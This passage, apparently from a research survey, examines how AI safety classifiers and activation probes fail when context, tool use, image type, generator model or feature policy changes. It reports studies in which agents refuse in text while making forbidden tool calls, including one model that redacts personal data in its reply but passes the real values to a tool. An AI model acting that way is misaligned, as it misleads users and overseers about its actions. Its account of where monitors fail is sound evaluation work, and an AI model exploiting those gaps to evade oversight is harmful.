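She and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither helped much. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason at length reduced flips by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on responses. The smaller one ran out of space for its reasoning in about a fifth of cases and gave no verdict. Instructing the classifiers to ignore the passages reduced flips on responses for all five. On requests, it reduced flips for only three, and regressions made up a larger share of the remaining flips for four.

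A company could also leave the passages out of the classifier's input, as in the first of the two judgments. This is probably the best choice when the classifier can apply the policy without them. But the classifier needs them if the policy makes an exception for quoted sources, as the invented policy for the document search tool does, because it can't identify a quotation without the source.

### Actions that are harmful only in some situations

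Without context, a classifier may be unable to judge an agent's action correctly. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a file server that suddenly starts writing a lot of data. If the nightly archiving job is running, an agent can safely log the event and wait for a person to review it. But if a monitor shows that a process has encrypted 4,000 files in 90 seconds and renamed them with the ending ".locked", the cause is probably ransomware, and waiting is harmful.

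The agent's action, "log and wait", is the same in both situations. A classifier that receives only the action a computes some function f(a), so it gives the same verdict both times and must be wrong once, however much it is trained. To be right both times, it has to compute f(a, s), where s describes the state of the world.

Choi and Kwon wrote 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful after the situation changes. They audited the scenarios by hand, covering computer incidents, data handling, payments and physical devices. They tested four checks on these harmful actions, the 24 actions that would have been right instead, and six openly destructive actions.

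| Check | Harmful actions caught (of 24) | Right actions blocked (of 24) | Openly destructive actions caught (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that looks for set patterns in the text | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Language model with a fixed company policy | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Language model that also sees the situation | 24 | 0 | 6 |

The zeros are less surprising because the scenarios are built around actions that seem harmless on their own. The 24 examples were chosen for this purpose, so nobody can use them to estimate how often such situations arise in practice, and Choi and Kwon do not try to. They also treat the perfect score in the last row as an upper bound, since that model received the facts that decided each case. In real use, those facts may be buried in a long log or missing from it. The design of the scenarios does not explain why Llama Guard 4 missed half of the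 six destructive actions, since a simple pattern filter caught them all.

Whether a tool call is allowed can depend as much on who gave the instruction as on the state of a server. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) built 123 pairs of cases in which the tool calls were exactly the same. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from an untrusted source, such as a web page the agent had read. Under Ray's rule, only the user can authorise an action, so a classifier that sees only the call can do no better than chance on these pairs.

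Some models still failed when they could see the source. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gave both members of every pair the same risk score. One with three billion rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108, while one with seven billion got 116 of the 123 right. A company that supplies more context therefore has to check that its classifier can use it. Context can also do harm, as it did with the Wikipedia passages, so the test should include exactly the context that the classifier will receive in the feature.

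### From safe text to safe tool calls

An agent often produces a written reply and a tool call in the same task, and the two can contradict each other. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) asked six generators to take forbidden actions in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and gave them simulated tools that could carry out those actions. All six sometimes refused in the text while making the forbidden call. Even with system instructions that stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs. With instructions that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call. GPT-5.2 sometimes blanked out personal data in its reply but put the real values into the call.

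*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five open models. Between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. The version of each request used with tools also named the tool to use, which may have encouraged some of the calls.

Both studies measured generators and tested no output-safety classifier. They are still relevant because a classifier that reads only the reply would pass a proper refusal while the call went ahead.

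*RAIL Guard* (2026) compared a check on the text alone with a check before each action. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text check hardly reduced unsafe calls, while the check before each action reduced them substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception, making unsafe calls in 2.4% of cases with the text check and 6.8% with the check before each action. *RAIL Guard* attributes this to a close match between what the model refuses in text and what it declines to do. Better text safety doesn't guarantee such a match. GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on content safety but made unsafe calls about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%).

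In Ray's tests, the classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a hand-made set of tool calls and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable ones. On tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it caught only 54% of the attackers' goals, with a similar false-positive rate of 10%. Ray concludes that categories of harmful content transfer "only partly to agent-policy violations".

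A likely reason for this drop is that many of the attackers' goals look like ordinary errands, such as a payment, unless the classifier knows who asked for them. The format of a tool call cannot explain the drop, because the AgentDojo items were plain instructions and Llama Guard 3 did better on the tool calls. With only 35 attackers' goals in the test, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 40% and 70%.

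Developers have begun to build classifiers for this job. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents TS-Guard, which judges an agent's tool calls one at a time and can assign three levels of risk. A company with an email agent could use such a classifier for the tool calls and keep its shared one for the text of the emails. It would still need to test both, since PolicyGuard, another specialised classifier, scored poorly on a different test of agents.

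### Photographs and generated images

Image classifiers face a similar problem when a company moves them from users' photographs to the output of an image generator. Qu, Shen and colleagues (*UnsafeBench*, 2024) labelled about 10,000 images, half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They tested five conventional classifiers and three based on general models that can read images. Classifiers trained only on real-world images, such as NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, were less effective on the AI-generated images.

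Many of the generated pictures showed unsafe content in an artistic style or arranged several images in a grid, and on average they were noisier and more complex than the others. A person might consider these differences irrelevant to safety. About 44% of the generated pictures were unsafe, compared with 36% of the others. That higher base rate alone would have raised F1, so it can't explain the lower scores.

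The remedy resembled UniGuard's. Qu and colleagues trained a general image-reading model on both kinds of picture, and it performed best of the classifiers they compared on five outside datasets. The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure such gains, because the annotators agreed only moderately about which images were unsafe (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

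Image generators and classifiers have both changed a lot since 2024, so the gap may be larger or smaller today. But newer classifiers are still sensitive to the kind of input. NVIDIA's, for example, had a higher false-positive rate on questions about document images. A company that adds a tool for reading scanned contracts would need to measure false positives on scanned contracts, even if its classifier already works well on holiday photographs.

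## When a different model writes the output

A company can replace a feature's generator with a newer or cheaper model without changing the feature's users, format or policy. How this affects the classifier depends on what the classifier takes as input.

A text reader, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, takes in the words that the generator wrote. A representation reader, such as a probe, takes in the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes those words. If x is a text and h(x) is the list of numbers that the generator computes for it:

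text reader's score = g(x)

representation reader's score = g(h(x))

A new generator changes h but not g. A text reader therefore gives the same sentence the same score whichever model wrote it, and becomes less accurate only if the new generator more often writes sentences that the reader misclassifies. A representation reader can give the same sentence a new score, so it may fail even if the new generator writes exactly what the old one did. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes the trade-off that text readers are easier to reuse across models but can't use what happens inside a model before it produces text.

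Some representation readers use the internal numbers of a separate model that is used only to process text for the classifier. If the company keeps that model fixed, changing the generator affects the classifier in the same way it would affect a text reader.

### Text readers and ten generators

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers on 12 public datasets. They also grouped responses to jailbreak attacks (prompts designed to get around a generator's safety training) by the generator that wrote them, which gave ten groups of 33 to 69 responses. The table shows F1 for five of the classifiers on four of the groups, with the expected calibration error in brackets, both in percent.

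| Classifier | Llama 2 (69 responses) | Qwen (62) | Koala (59) | Starling (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0 (27.4) | 82.4 (17.1) | 77.5 (36.5) | 91.2 (27.6) |
| WildGuard | 80.0 (17.0) | 91.3 (9.2) | 81.6 (37.3) | 92.5 (18.6) |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 31.2 (40.8) | 66.7 (27.1) | 69.9 (31.3) | 84.4 (27.8) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6 (24.1) | 79.1 (14.4) | 75.3 (26.2) | 87.5 (26.0) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 80.0 (12.8) | 100.0 (3.0) | 92.8 (16.0) | 89.2 (27.7) |

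Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers trained on responses from only one generator perform poorly on responses from others. Meta trained Llama Guard on responses from its own Llama models, while WildGuard's training data came from a wider range of models. But Llama Guard 3 had its lowest F1 on responses from Llama 2, the generator that should have been most familiar to it. Eight of the nine classifiers did worst on Llama 2's responses, which suggests that something about those responses lowered scores across classifiers.

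The most likely cause is the base rate, since F1 rises with the share of harmful outputs. Liu and colleagues report the number of responses from each generator but not how many were harmful. A classifier with constant recall of 87% and a false-positive rate fixed at 12% would have an F1 of 59 if 10% of the responses were harmful and 92 if 84% were, which is almost exactly Llama Guard 3's range.

Some of the missing counts can be worked out from the scores. There are only 37 responses from Starling, so WildGuard's F1 of 92.5 on them is possible only if it made 31 correct flags and five errors. At least 31 of the 37 responses (84%) were therefore harmful. Flagging all 37 would have produced an F1 of at least 91.2, so Llama Guard 3's score of 91.2 is no better than flagging everything.

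For Llama 2, all nine F1 scores are consistent with six harmful responses out of 69, though other counts also fit. If there were six, a classifier that flagged every response would have an F1 of only 16, and Llama Guard 3's 60 on Llama 2 would be more impressive than its 91 on Starling.

WildGuard's calibration error was 9 points on Qwen's responses and 37 on Koala's. The two groups are small, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one number to make all its confidence scores more or less extreme. WildGuard's error fell to 7 points on Qwen and 35 on Koala, so the gap remained. The cause is uncertain, because the groups may also differ in the requests and attacks that produced the responses.

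Another of their experiments suggests one way a new generator could cause errors. They replaced the response with a single space, which cannot be harmful, and asked Llama Guard 3 to judge the response. It gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. A classifier that relies this heavily on the prompt might wrongly flag many replies from a generator that refuses harmful requests in a few words.

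### A newer test with equal base rates

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) removes the base-rate problem by comparing four classifiers on a dataset in which half the outputs from every combination of generator and attack are harmful. To build it, the researchers attacked four generators from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of Gemma 3) with 100 harmful requests and five attack methods. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs, and the researchers selected 2,746 of those for the balanced dataset.

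When the attack was a direct request, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 and 58% of those from the larger Gemma, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Base rates cannot explain the difference, but chance could account for part of it, because each combination of attack and model had only about 140 outputs on average. The effect of changing the model also depended on the attack. Direct requests were among the hardest cases for the classifier when Llama 3.1 answered them, but were considerably easier when the larger Gemma did.

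A different threshold would not have helped much. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC does not depend on the threshold, and a value of 1 means perfect ranking while 0.5 means chance. On Llama 3.1's outputs, the classifier JailJudge had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

Classifiers normally do far better than this. To save labelling work, the researchers had people label only the outputs that StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals and kept the harmless outputs that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The comparison between generators is more useful than the low accuracy, although StrongREJECT may have filtered some generators' outputs differently from others'.

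Classifiers that read text probably work better on some generators' output than on others', given these results and the retrieval experiment, in which the number of flipped verdicts depended on the generator. The evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much accuracy a classifier would lose after an ordinary model update.

### Simulated drift in a representation reader

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger failure in representation readers. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and used two small Qwen models to convert each comment into an embedding, a list of about 900 to 1,000 numbers. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and trained a simple linear classifier on 7,000 of them. The classifier's AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 on unaltered test comments.

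Sahoo and colleagues then added random noise to the test embeddings without changing the classifier. At a noise level of 0.028, AUC fell to 0.50, which is chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier's confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its wrong verdicts. A team that watched only average confidence could easily have missed the failure. They conclude that companies must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

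The abstract describes noise of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, which makes the classifier look extraordinarily fragile. But the main formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the total length of the noise is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

Random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1, so the angle of the turn is

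arctan(0.60 / 1) ≈ 31°

Noise at a level of 0.01 did little damage, but it already turns an embedding by about 17°. A one-degree turn matches a different version of the experiment, in which the researchers moved every embedding by a total of 0.02 in one fixed direction.

Moving all embeddings by the same amount in the same direction changes all of a linear classifier's scores by almost the same amount. Harmful comments should therefore still rank above harmless ones, and AUC should hardly change. But Sahoo and colleagues report that AUC fell to around chance at the largest shift, which does not fit their formula.

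The bigger weakness is that no model update took place. The main experiment adds noise to each comment's embedding independently, which destroys information about the comment. An actual update applies one new set of weights to all texts, so the embeddings of similar texts tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not resemble the drift from real updates.

### Real successor models

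Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, which had not yet been through chat training. He then applied each probe unchanged to two real successors of its model, one trained for chat and the other on a stronger model's written reasoning.

In the successors, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but AUC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In a preliminary run, the internal representations of individual prompts turned by an average of 16° to 38° in the reasoning models, about as far as under the simulated noise that ruined the toxicity classifier. In the same run, the representations turned by only about 1° in models trained further by reinforcement learning alone, and those models' AUC changed by at most 0.002.

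A probe can still work after such a rotation because it reads only one direction and ignores movement at right angles to it. But its verdicts can change even if its ranking of prompts stays stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in 16 public model updates. For each update, they trained a probe on the old model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran the same probe and threshold on the new model. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in another.

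The largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a Mistral base model was replaced by its chat version. A probe meant to flag one harmless prompt in 100 would have flagged about one in seven. The table shows four updates from one chat model to the next, which are closer to the changes a company would make to an existing feature.

| Update | False-positive rate after, relative to before | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) | AUC before | AUC after |
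|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8 | 36.5 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 | 2.25 times | 77.3 | 83.9 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct to Qwen2.5 | 1.03 times | 74.3 | 69.7 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.17 times | 73.2 | 74.1 | 0.978 | 0.977 |

The Mistral update is the dangerous one because the probe lost half its recall while its AUC barely changed. Users would have noticed only that it blocked fewer harmless requests.

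For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold is set to flag 1% of them, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average and flags 9% of harmless prompts. If the update instead lowers every score by one standard deviation, the threshold flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts, but it also flags fewer harmful ones. AUC doesn't change in either case, because shifting every score by the same amount keeps the prompts in the same order.

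In practice the spread of the scores also changes. Shire and Kim found that the average and the spread together accounted for most of the change in the false-positive rate. A calculation from these two numbers came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 comparisons, which covered nine updates and several layers of each model.

### Why some studies find larger losses

Duan found that updating a model often makes even the ranking worse. He tested probes for four tasks at six depths in each of two models, after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Probes for personal data were the most fragile of the four, and those for harmfulness were in the middle.

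Part of the disagreement probably comes from where the probes read. Duan's probes used the numbers at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim over the whole prompt or the whole user message. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, probes from a base model still worked on the further-trained model at the positions of the text itself, but only partly at the position where the model forms its answer.

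Results also depend on layer depth. Shire and Kim chose the best layer for each probe before the update, whereas Duan counted results from all six depths. Shire and Kim saw larger losses at other layers, up to 0.106 in AUC.

All of these studies mainly tested probes that read users' prompts, so they provide less evidence about probes that read outputs. In a comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for output probes and 0.030 for prompt probes. Output probes may therefore be more fragile than the studies of prompts suggest, but 12 cases are too few to establish this.

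The information usually survives an update. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also restored the ranking without new labels, by running the same texts through the old and new models and learning a map from the new numbers back to the old ones. However, when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one left the false-positive rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test, and the other did so in about half.

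### Updating the generator in an existing feature

Suppose the company replaces version 5 of its chat model with version 6 and changes nothing else in the chat assistant. If its classifier reads only the text of replies, running it on the old labelled replies will produce the same recall and false-positive rate as before, because neither the replies nor the classifier has changed. The result would be the same after any model update, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier works on version 6's replies.

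The company needs replies generated by version 6. It can reuse the stored prompts so a change in users doesn't distort the comparison, but people have to label the new replies. The company should then compare recall and false-positive rates rather than F1, because F1 depends on the base rate, which may be different for version 6.

With a representation reader, the company can reuse its stored harmless texts by feeding them through version 6 and counting how many the probe now flags. Since the texts are the same, any change in the count comes from the new model's internal numbers. Shire and Kim tested a version of this check that estimates the new false-positive rate from the average and spread of the scores. Across combinations of update and layer, it detected 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A check based on a large drop in AUC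 detected only 2% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved.

If the false-positive rate has moved, the company can use the same stored texts to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts, this brought the rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. Recall may still be lower than before, though. After Mistral's change from base to chat model, the new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40%. The company therefore also needs to run stored harmful texts through version 6 and retrain the probe if recall is too low. It then has to test the probe on version 6's own replies, as it would test a text reader.

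Sometimes the old probe will not run on the new model. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because Gemma 3's internal lists of numbers have a different length. A company that switches to another developer's generator will often have the same problem.

Researchers are developing probes that can be transferred between models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) builds probes that use a shared set of reference texts, called anchors, instead of one model's raw activations. These probes degraded less than ordinary ones after fine-tuning and quantization. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) used unlabelled text to fit maps that transfer probes between 30 pairs of models. Maps that matched the two models' activations more closely did not necessarily transfer the probes better. A company that used such a map would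 still have to check the probe's threshold on the new model.

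## When features disagree about what counts as harm

Two features can share a format and a generator but still need different verdicts on the same output because their policies differ. Suppose a company offers one writing tool to novelists and another to small children, and both produce a scene in which a detective finds a man stabbed to death. Blocking the scene would be a false positive in the novelists' tool, where it is ordinary crime fiction, but showing it would be a false negative in the children's tool. A classifier that receives only the scene gives it the same score in both tools.

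Separate thresholds would be enough for this scene alone. If the scene scores 0.80, the company can set a threshold of 0.90 for novelists and 0.50 for children. The difficulty starts when the tools also produce other outputs. The scores below are invented.

| Output | Score | Novelist's tool | Children's story writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detective finds a stabbed man | 0.80 | Harmless | Harmful |
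| A character gives working instructions for a bomb | 0.60 | Harmful | Harmful |
| Children have fun hiding in an old freezer | 0.10 | Harmless | Harmful |

As with the dragon's threat and the matches, no threshold can reorder these scores. The novelist's tool would need a threshold above 0.80 to let the murder through and no higher than 0.60 to stop the bomb instructions. In the children's story writer, a threshold of 0.10 would catch all three outputs, but it would probably also block many harmless stories. Setting the threshold by how bad each kind of error is doesn't help either, because that method works only if the score estimates harm under the feature's own policy.

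Tests can hide the problem if they use the wrong labels. Under the children's policy, flagging the murder counts as a success, so a company that tested its classifier only on labels from that policy could measure excellent recall and then block much of novelists' crime fiction.

### Harms that every feature forbids

Some labels hardly vary between features. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects rules from more than 150 published safety policies. One social media rule forbids child sexual abuse material "including fictional or AI-generated depictions", so under that rule fiction would not be exempt, even in a novelist's tool. Working bomb instructions are similar, because they are just as usable when a fictional character recites them.

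Other labels, such as those for insults, swearing, fictional violence and financial advice, depend on the feature's audience and purpose. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. Similarly, a question about pain during sex belongs in a health forum but perhaps not in a homework helper.

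A single category often includes both harms that depend on the feature and harms that don't. "Violence" covers the detective's discovery, which counts as harm only in some features, and a credible threat against a neighbour, which counts as harm in all of them. A company can therefore write one shared section of policy for the stable harms and reuse the human labels made under it, but it still needs to measure recall on those harms in each feature.

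### Fixed categories in unfamiliar domains

Kang and colleagues also tested how well classifiers handle the rules of different domains. They had language models write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it. They then ran 19 classifiers on the resulting items, which numbered more than 100,000 across eight domains. The table shows F1 for four of the classifiers in parts of six domains.

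| Classifier | Streaming services | EU AI Act | Finance | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 64.7 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 33.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43.2 | 11.7 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 69.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.9 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

About half the items were harmful, so flagging everything would score about 67. None of the 19 classifiers scored that high on code, including Granite Guardian, which did well in finance and education.

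Scores varied much less within a domain. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 between 62 and 66 on messaging, community and streaming services, which all belong to the social media domain. This is mildly encouraging for a company whose features are similar. Within a single policy, though, some categories were far harder than others. On Instagram's rules, the 19 classifiers averaged 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation.

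These results cannot show how much of the unevenness comes from policy. Finance and education have different rules, but they also differ in vocabulary and in the harm people attempt. The items are also machine-written, and most of the source policies are Western.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the policy, because it tests the same classifier on the same posts under two sets of rules. The study labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under Bluesky's own policy. A quarter of the posts were a random sample, of which 2.7% were harmful. On the random sample, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its instructions. Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is derived from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

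Bluesky's policy made Llama Guard 4 more accurate, but it caught only half of the harmful posts, while Llama 4 Scout caught 83% and had fewer wrong flags as a share of its total. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed set of categories limits how far instructions can steer a model. Llama Guard 4 is also much smaller than Llama 4 Scout, which may contribute to the difference. The random sample had fewer than 30 harmful posts, so each one shifts recall by about four points, but the gap between the two models is much larger.

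The study uses posts that people wrote, often with images, whereas Llama Guard was trained on requests to AI systems and the systems' replies. The low scores therefore reflect both an unfamiliar kind of text and an unfamiliar policy. They are a poor estimate of how Llama Guard would do on a chat assistant's replies, but they do suggest that pasting a new policy into its instructions may not be enough to adapt it.

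### Switches, thresholds and written policies

Developers have responded by building classifiers that accept part or all of the policy at run time. Let x be the output, g the classifier's score, τ the threshold, C a list of active categories and p the text of a policy. A classifier may then flag an output under one of these conditions:

- Fixed categories: g(x) ≥ τ
- Category switches: g(x, C) ≥ τ
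- Written policy: g(x, p) ≥ τ

In OpenGuardrails, each request lists the categories to check and sets a threshold, so one copy of the model can serve several features. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, give the example of a bank that concentrates on data leaks and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing platform that turns off the filter for political content. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of "unsafe" serves as the score. Wang and Li call a threshold of 0.3 "low" and one of 0.7 "high". Teams could misread these labels, because the classifier is more sensitive at 0.3.

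Some classifiers also allow a separate threshold for each category. In a service that Mistral has since deprecated, a developer could set a threshold of 0.1 for sexual content and self-harm and ignore every other category. Separate thresholds would partly solve the novelist's problem. If the classifier labels the murder as violence and the bomb as weapons, the company can raise the violence threshold and leave the weapons threshold alone. But if the classifier's maker defined "violence" to include both fictional murders and real threats, the company can't allow the first and still block the second.

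A written policy can draw this distinction because it can define terms and make exceptions. Such policies can be long; Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's. When they added detailed rules to Bluesky's short label definitions, general-purpose models flagged roughly half as many posts, and F1 rose by up to 25%.

### How a classifier learns to read a policy

NVIDIA released Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B in late 2025. It takes a single text containing the user's prompt, the generator's reply and the policy, which can be as short as "Do not give financial advice". NVIDIA trained it from a small Google model. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote explanations of why existing labels were right, and NVIDIA condensed each to one sentence so that the classifier would answer faster. A developer can turn the written reasoning off for routine checks and on for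 unusual policies.

In June 2026, NVIDIA combined this ability with an image classifier in Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety. The model can name which of NVIDIA's standard categories an output violates. According to NVIDIA (2026), it can also write a short explanation before its verdict when it is given a custom policy.

Mistral's Shieldstral, from the summer of 2026, turns the policy into a question. Each request has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to judge. The model computes a raw value z for each of the two answers, and the score is

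s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* documentation tells developers to ask about one policy per call, so ten policies take ten calls. A team can control strictness through both the wording of the instruction and the threshold. If it changes the wording, a previously tuned threshold may no longer fit.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) trained its classifier on about 54 million examples. Most came from public datasets with different categories, converted to the same question format. For another 4.4 million, a language model rewrote harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. One rewritten text urges someone to set a house on fire while its occupants sleep. The classifier should answer yes when asked whether this text encourages physical violence, and no when asked about a neighbouring category.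 The text is equally harmful in both cases, so the classifier has to use the question to get both answers right.

Calvi and colleagues built a test with 52 narrow categories, none of which matched a training category one to one. On its validation set, training on public data alone gave an F1 of 61.1, and adding these contrasting examples raised it to 84.4. About 62% of the items called for a "yes", judging by the accuracy of a model that always answered "no", so always answering "yes" would have scored about 77. Training on public data alone therefore didn't teach the model to follow new policies well enough to beat a constant answer. The final version, which blends several trained models, reached 91.3 on the test itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large and writes out its reasoning first, scored 94.1.

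Shieldstral did much worse on Bluesky. Given Bluesky's policy, it caught 96% of the harmful posts in a random sample, but it flagged 34% of the whole sample, for an F1 of 0.13. The general Mistral model that Majumdar and colleagues compared it with had an F1 of 0.35. Shieldstral's F1 is low partly because few of the posts were harmful, but that doesn't explain the false alarms. Shieldstral also flagged 7% of posts from verified organisations, none of which were harmful, while the general model flagged fewer than 2%.

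The design of Mistral's test may explain the contrast. Every wrong answer was a text that was harmful in some other way, so the test measured whether Shieldstral could distinguish kinds of harm, such as kidnapping and assault, but not whether it would wrongly flag harmless text. Each policy was also a single question, without the many exceptions in Bluesky's policy. A tool for novelists produces a lot of harmless text and needs exceptions, so the Bluesky result is probably more relevant to it, even though that result comes from users' posts.

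### Rules that depend on other rules

A policy for novelists might permit violence in fiction, forbid it if the text doubles as instructions, and permit it again if the instructions could not work. Researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne tested this kind of dependence. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, had language models write 1,000 long conversations between users and chatbots, with three policies for each:

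- Level 0 has about 16 rules, each of which a reader can apply without the others.
- Level 1 adds exceptions that waive some rules and conditions that tighten others, for about 29 rules in all.
- Level 2 has about 33 rules with a similar structure, but expresses them through invented concepts that a model cannot know from its training.

A model had to list every rule that the conversation broke, usually five to seven of them. The table shows how often the list was exactly right. In the last two rows, the model judged one rule at a time and was given the related parts of the policy.

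| Model | Level 0 (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Exact agreement is a strict standard, and it is harder to meet on longer lists. If GPT-5.5 misjudged a little under 4% of rules, independently, it would get all 16 right about 54% of the time and all 29 right about 34%. These figures match its first two scores, so the exceptions may not have made the task much harder. The same error rate would give 29% at level 2, but it scored 13%, so the invented concepts did make the task harder. A feature that only has to block or pass an output can also act correctly when the list contains a mistake.

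At level 1, gpt-oss-safeguard drops from 38.6% to 2.0%, far more than the longer list can explain. It recovers most of that loss when it judges one rule at a time, so it can apply the rules but has trouble combining them. A company could split its policy into separate rules, but this would require about 29 calls per output and deciding which exceptions belong to which rule.

DynaGuard's results show that a score on one set of policies may be a poor guide to performance on another. DynaGuard had the second-highest F1 in Pham and colleagues' tests of changing policies, just ahead of their own UniGuard. Zhang and colleagues note that many rules in that benchmark concern style, such as never using emojis. Checking such rules is a different task from applying a safety rule to a long conversation.

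Some of the mistakes are directly relevant to fiction, since nearly every threat in a novel comes from a character. At level 0, models often matched a keyword without checking who was speaking. GPT-5.5, for example, treated statements that the chatbot had quoted or denied as the chatbot's own opinions.

### When the policy permits something offensive

A model may also follow a policy less reliably when the policy is more lenient than its training. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) labels each of 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, written for comments on live news, chat during video-game contests, shopping reviews and a programming forum. Each set allows whatever it doesn't forbid. The shopping rules forbid insults in general, whereas the gaming rules forbid only certain kinds, such as insults about gender. A committee of three language models produced the labels, and people settled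 the hardest cases.

More than 20 general language models then judged the texts. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues conclude that models react to how toxic the words sound, even when the rules permit them. This is plausible, but a lower base rate of harmful texts under the gaming rules probably explains some of the drop. General insults, the most common violation in the data with 591 cases, count as harmful only under the shopping rules. Comparing false-positive rates would separate the two explanations.

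Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the average F1 of six models on this task by only 0.03. Longer reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

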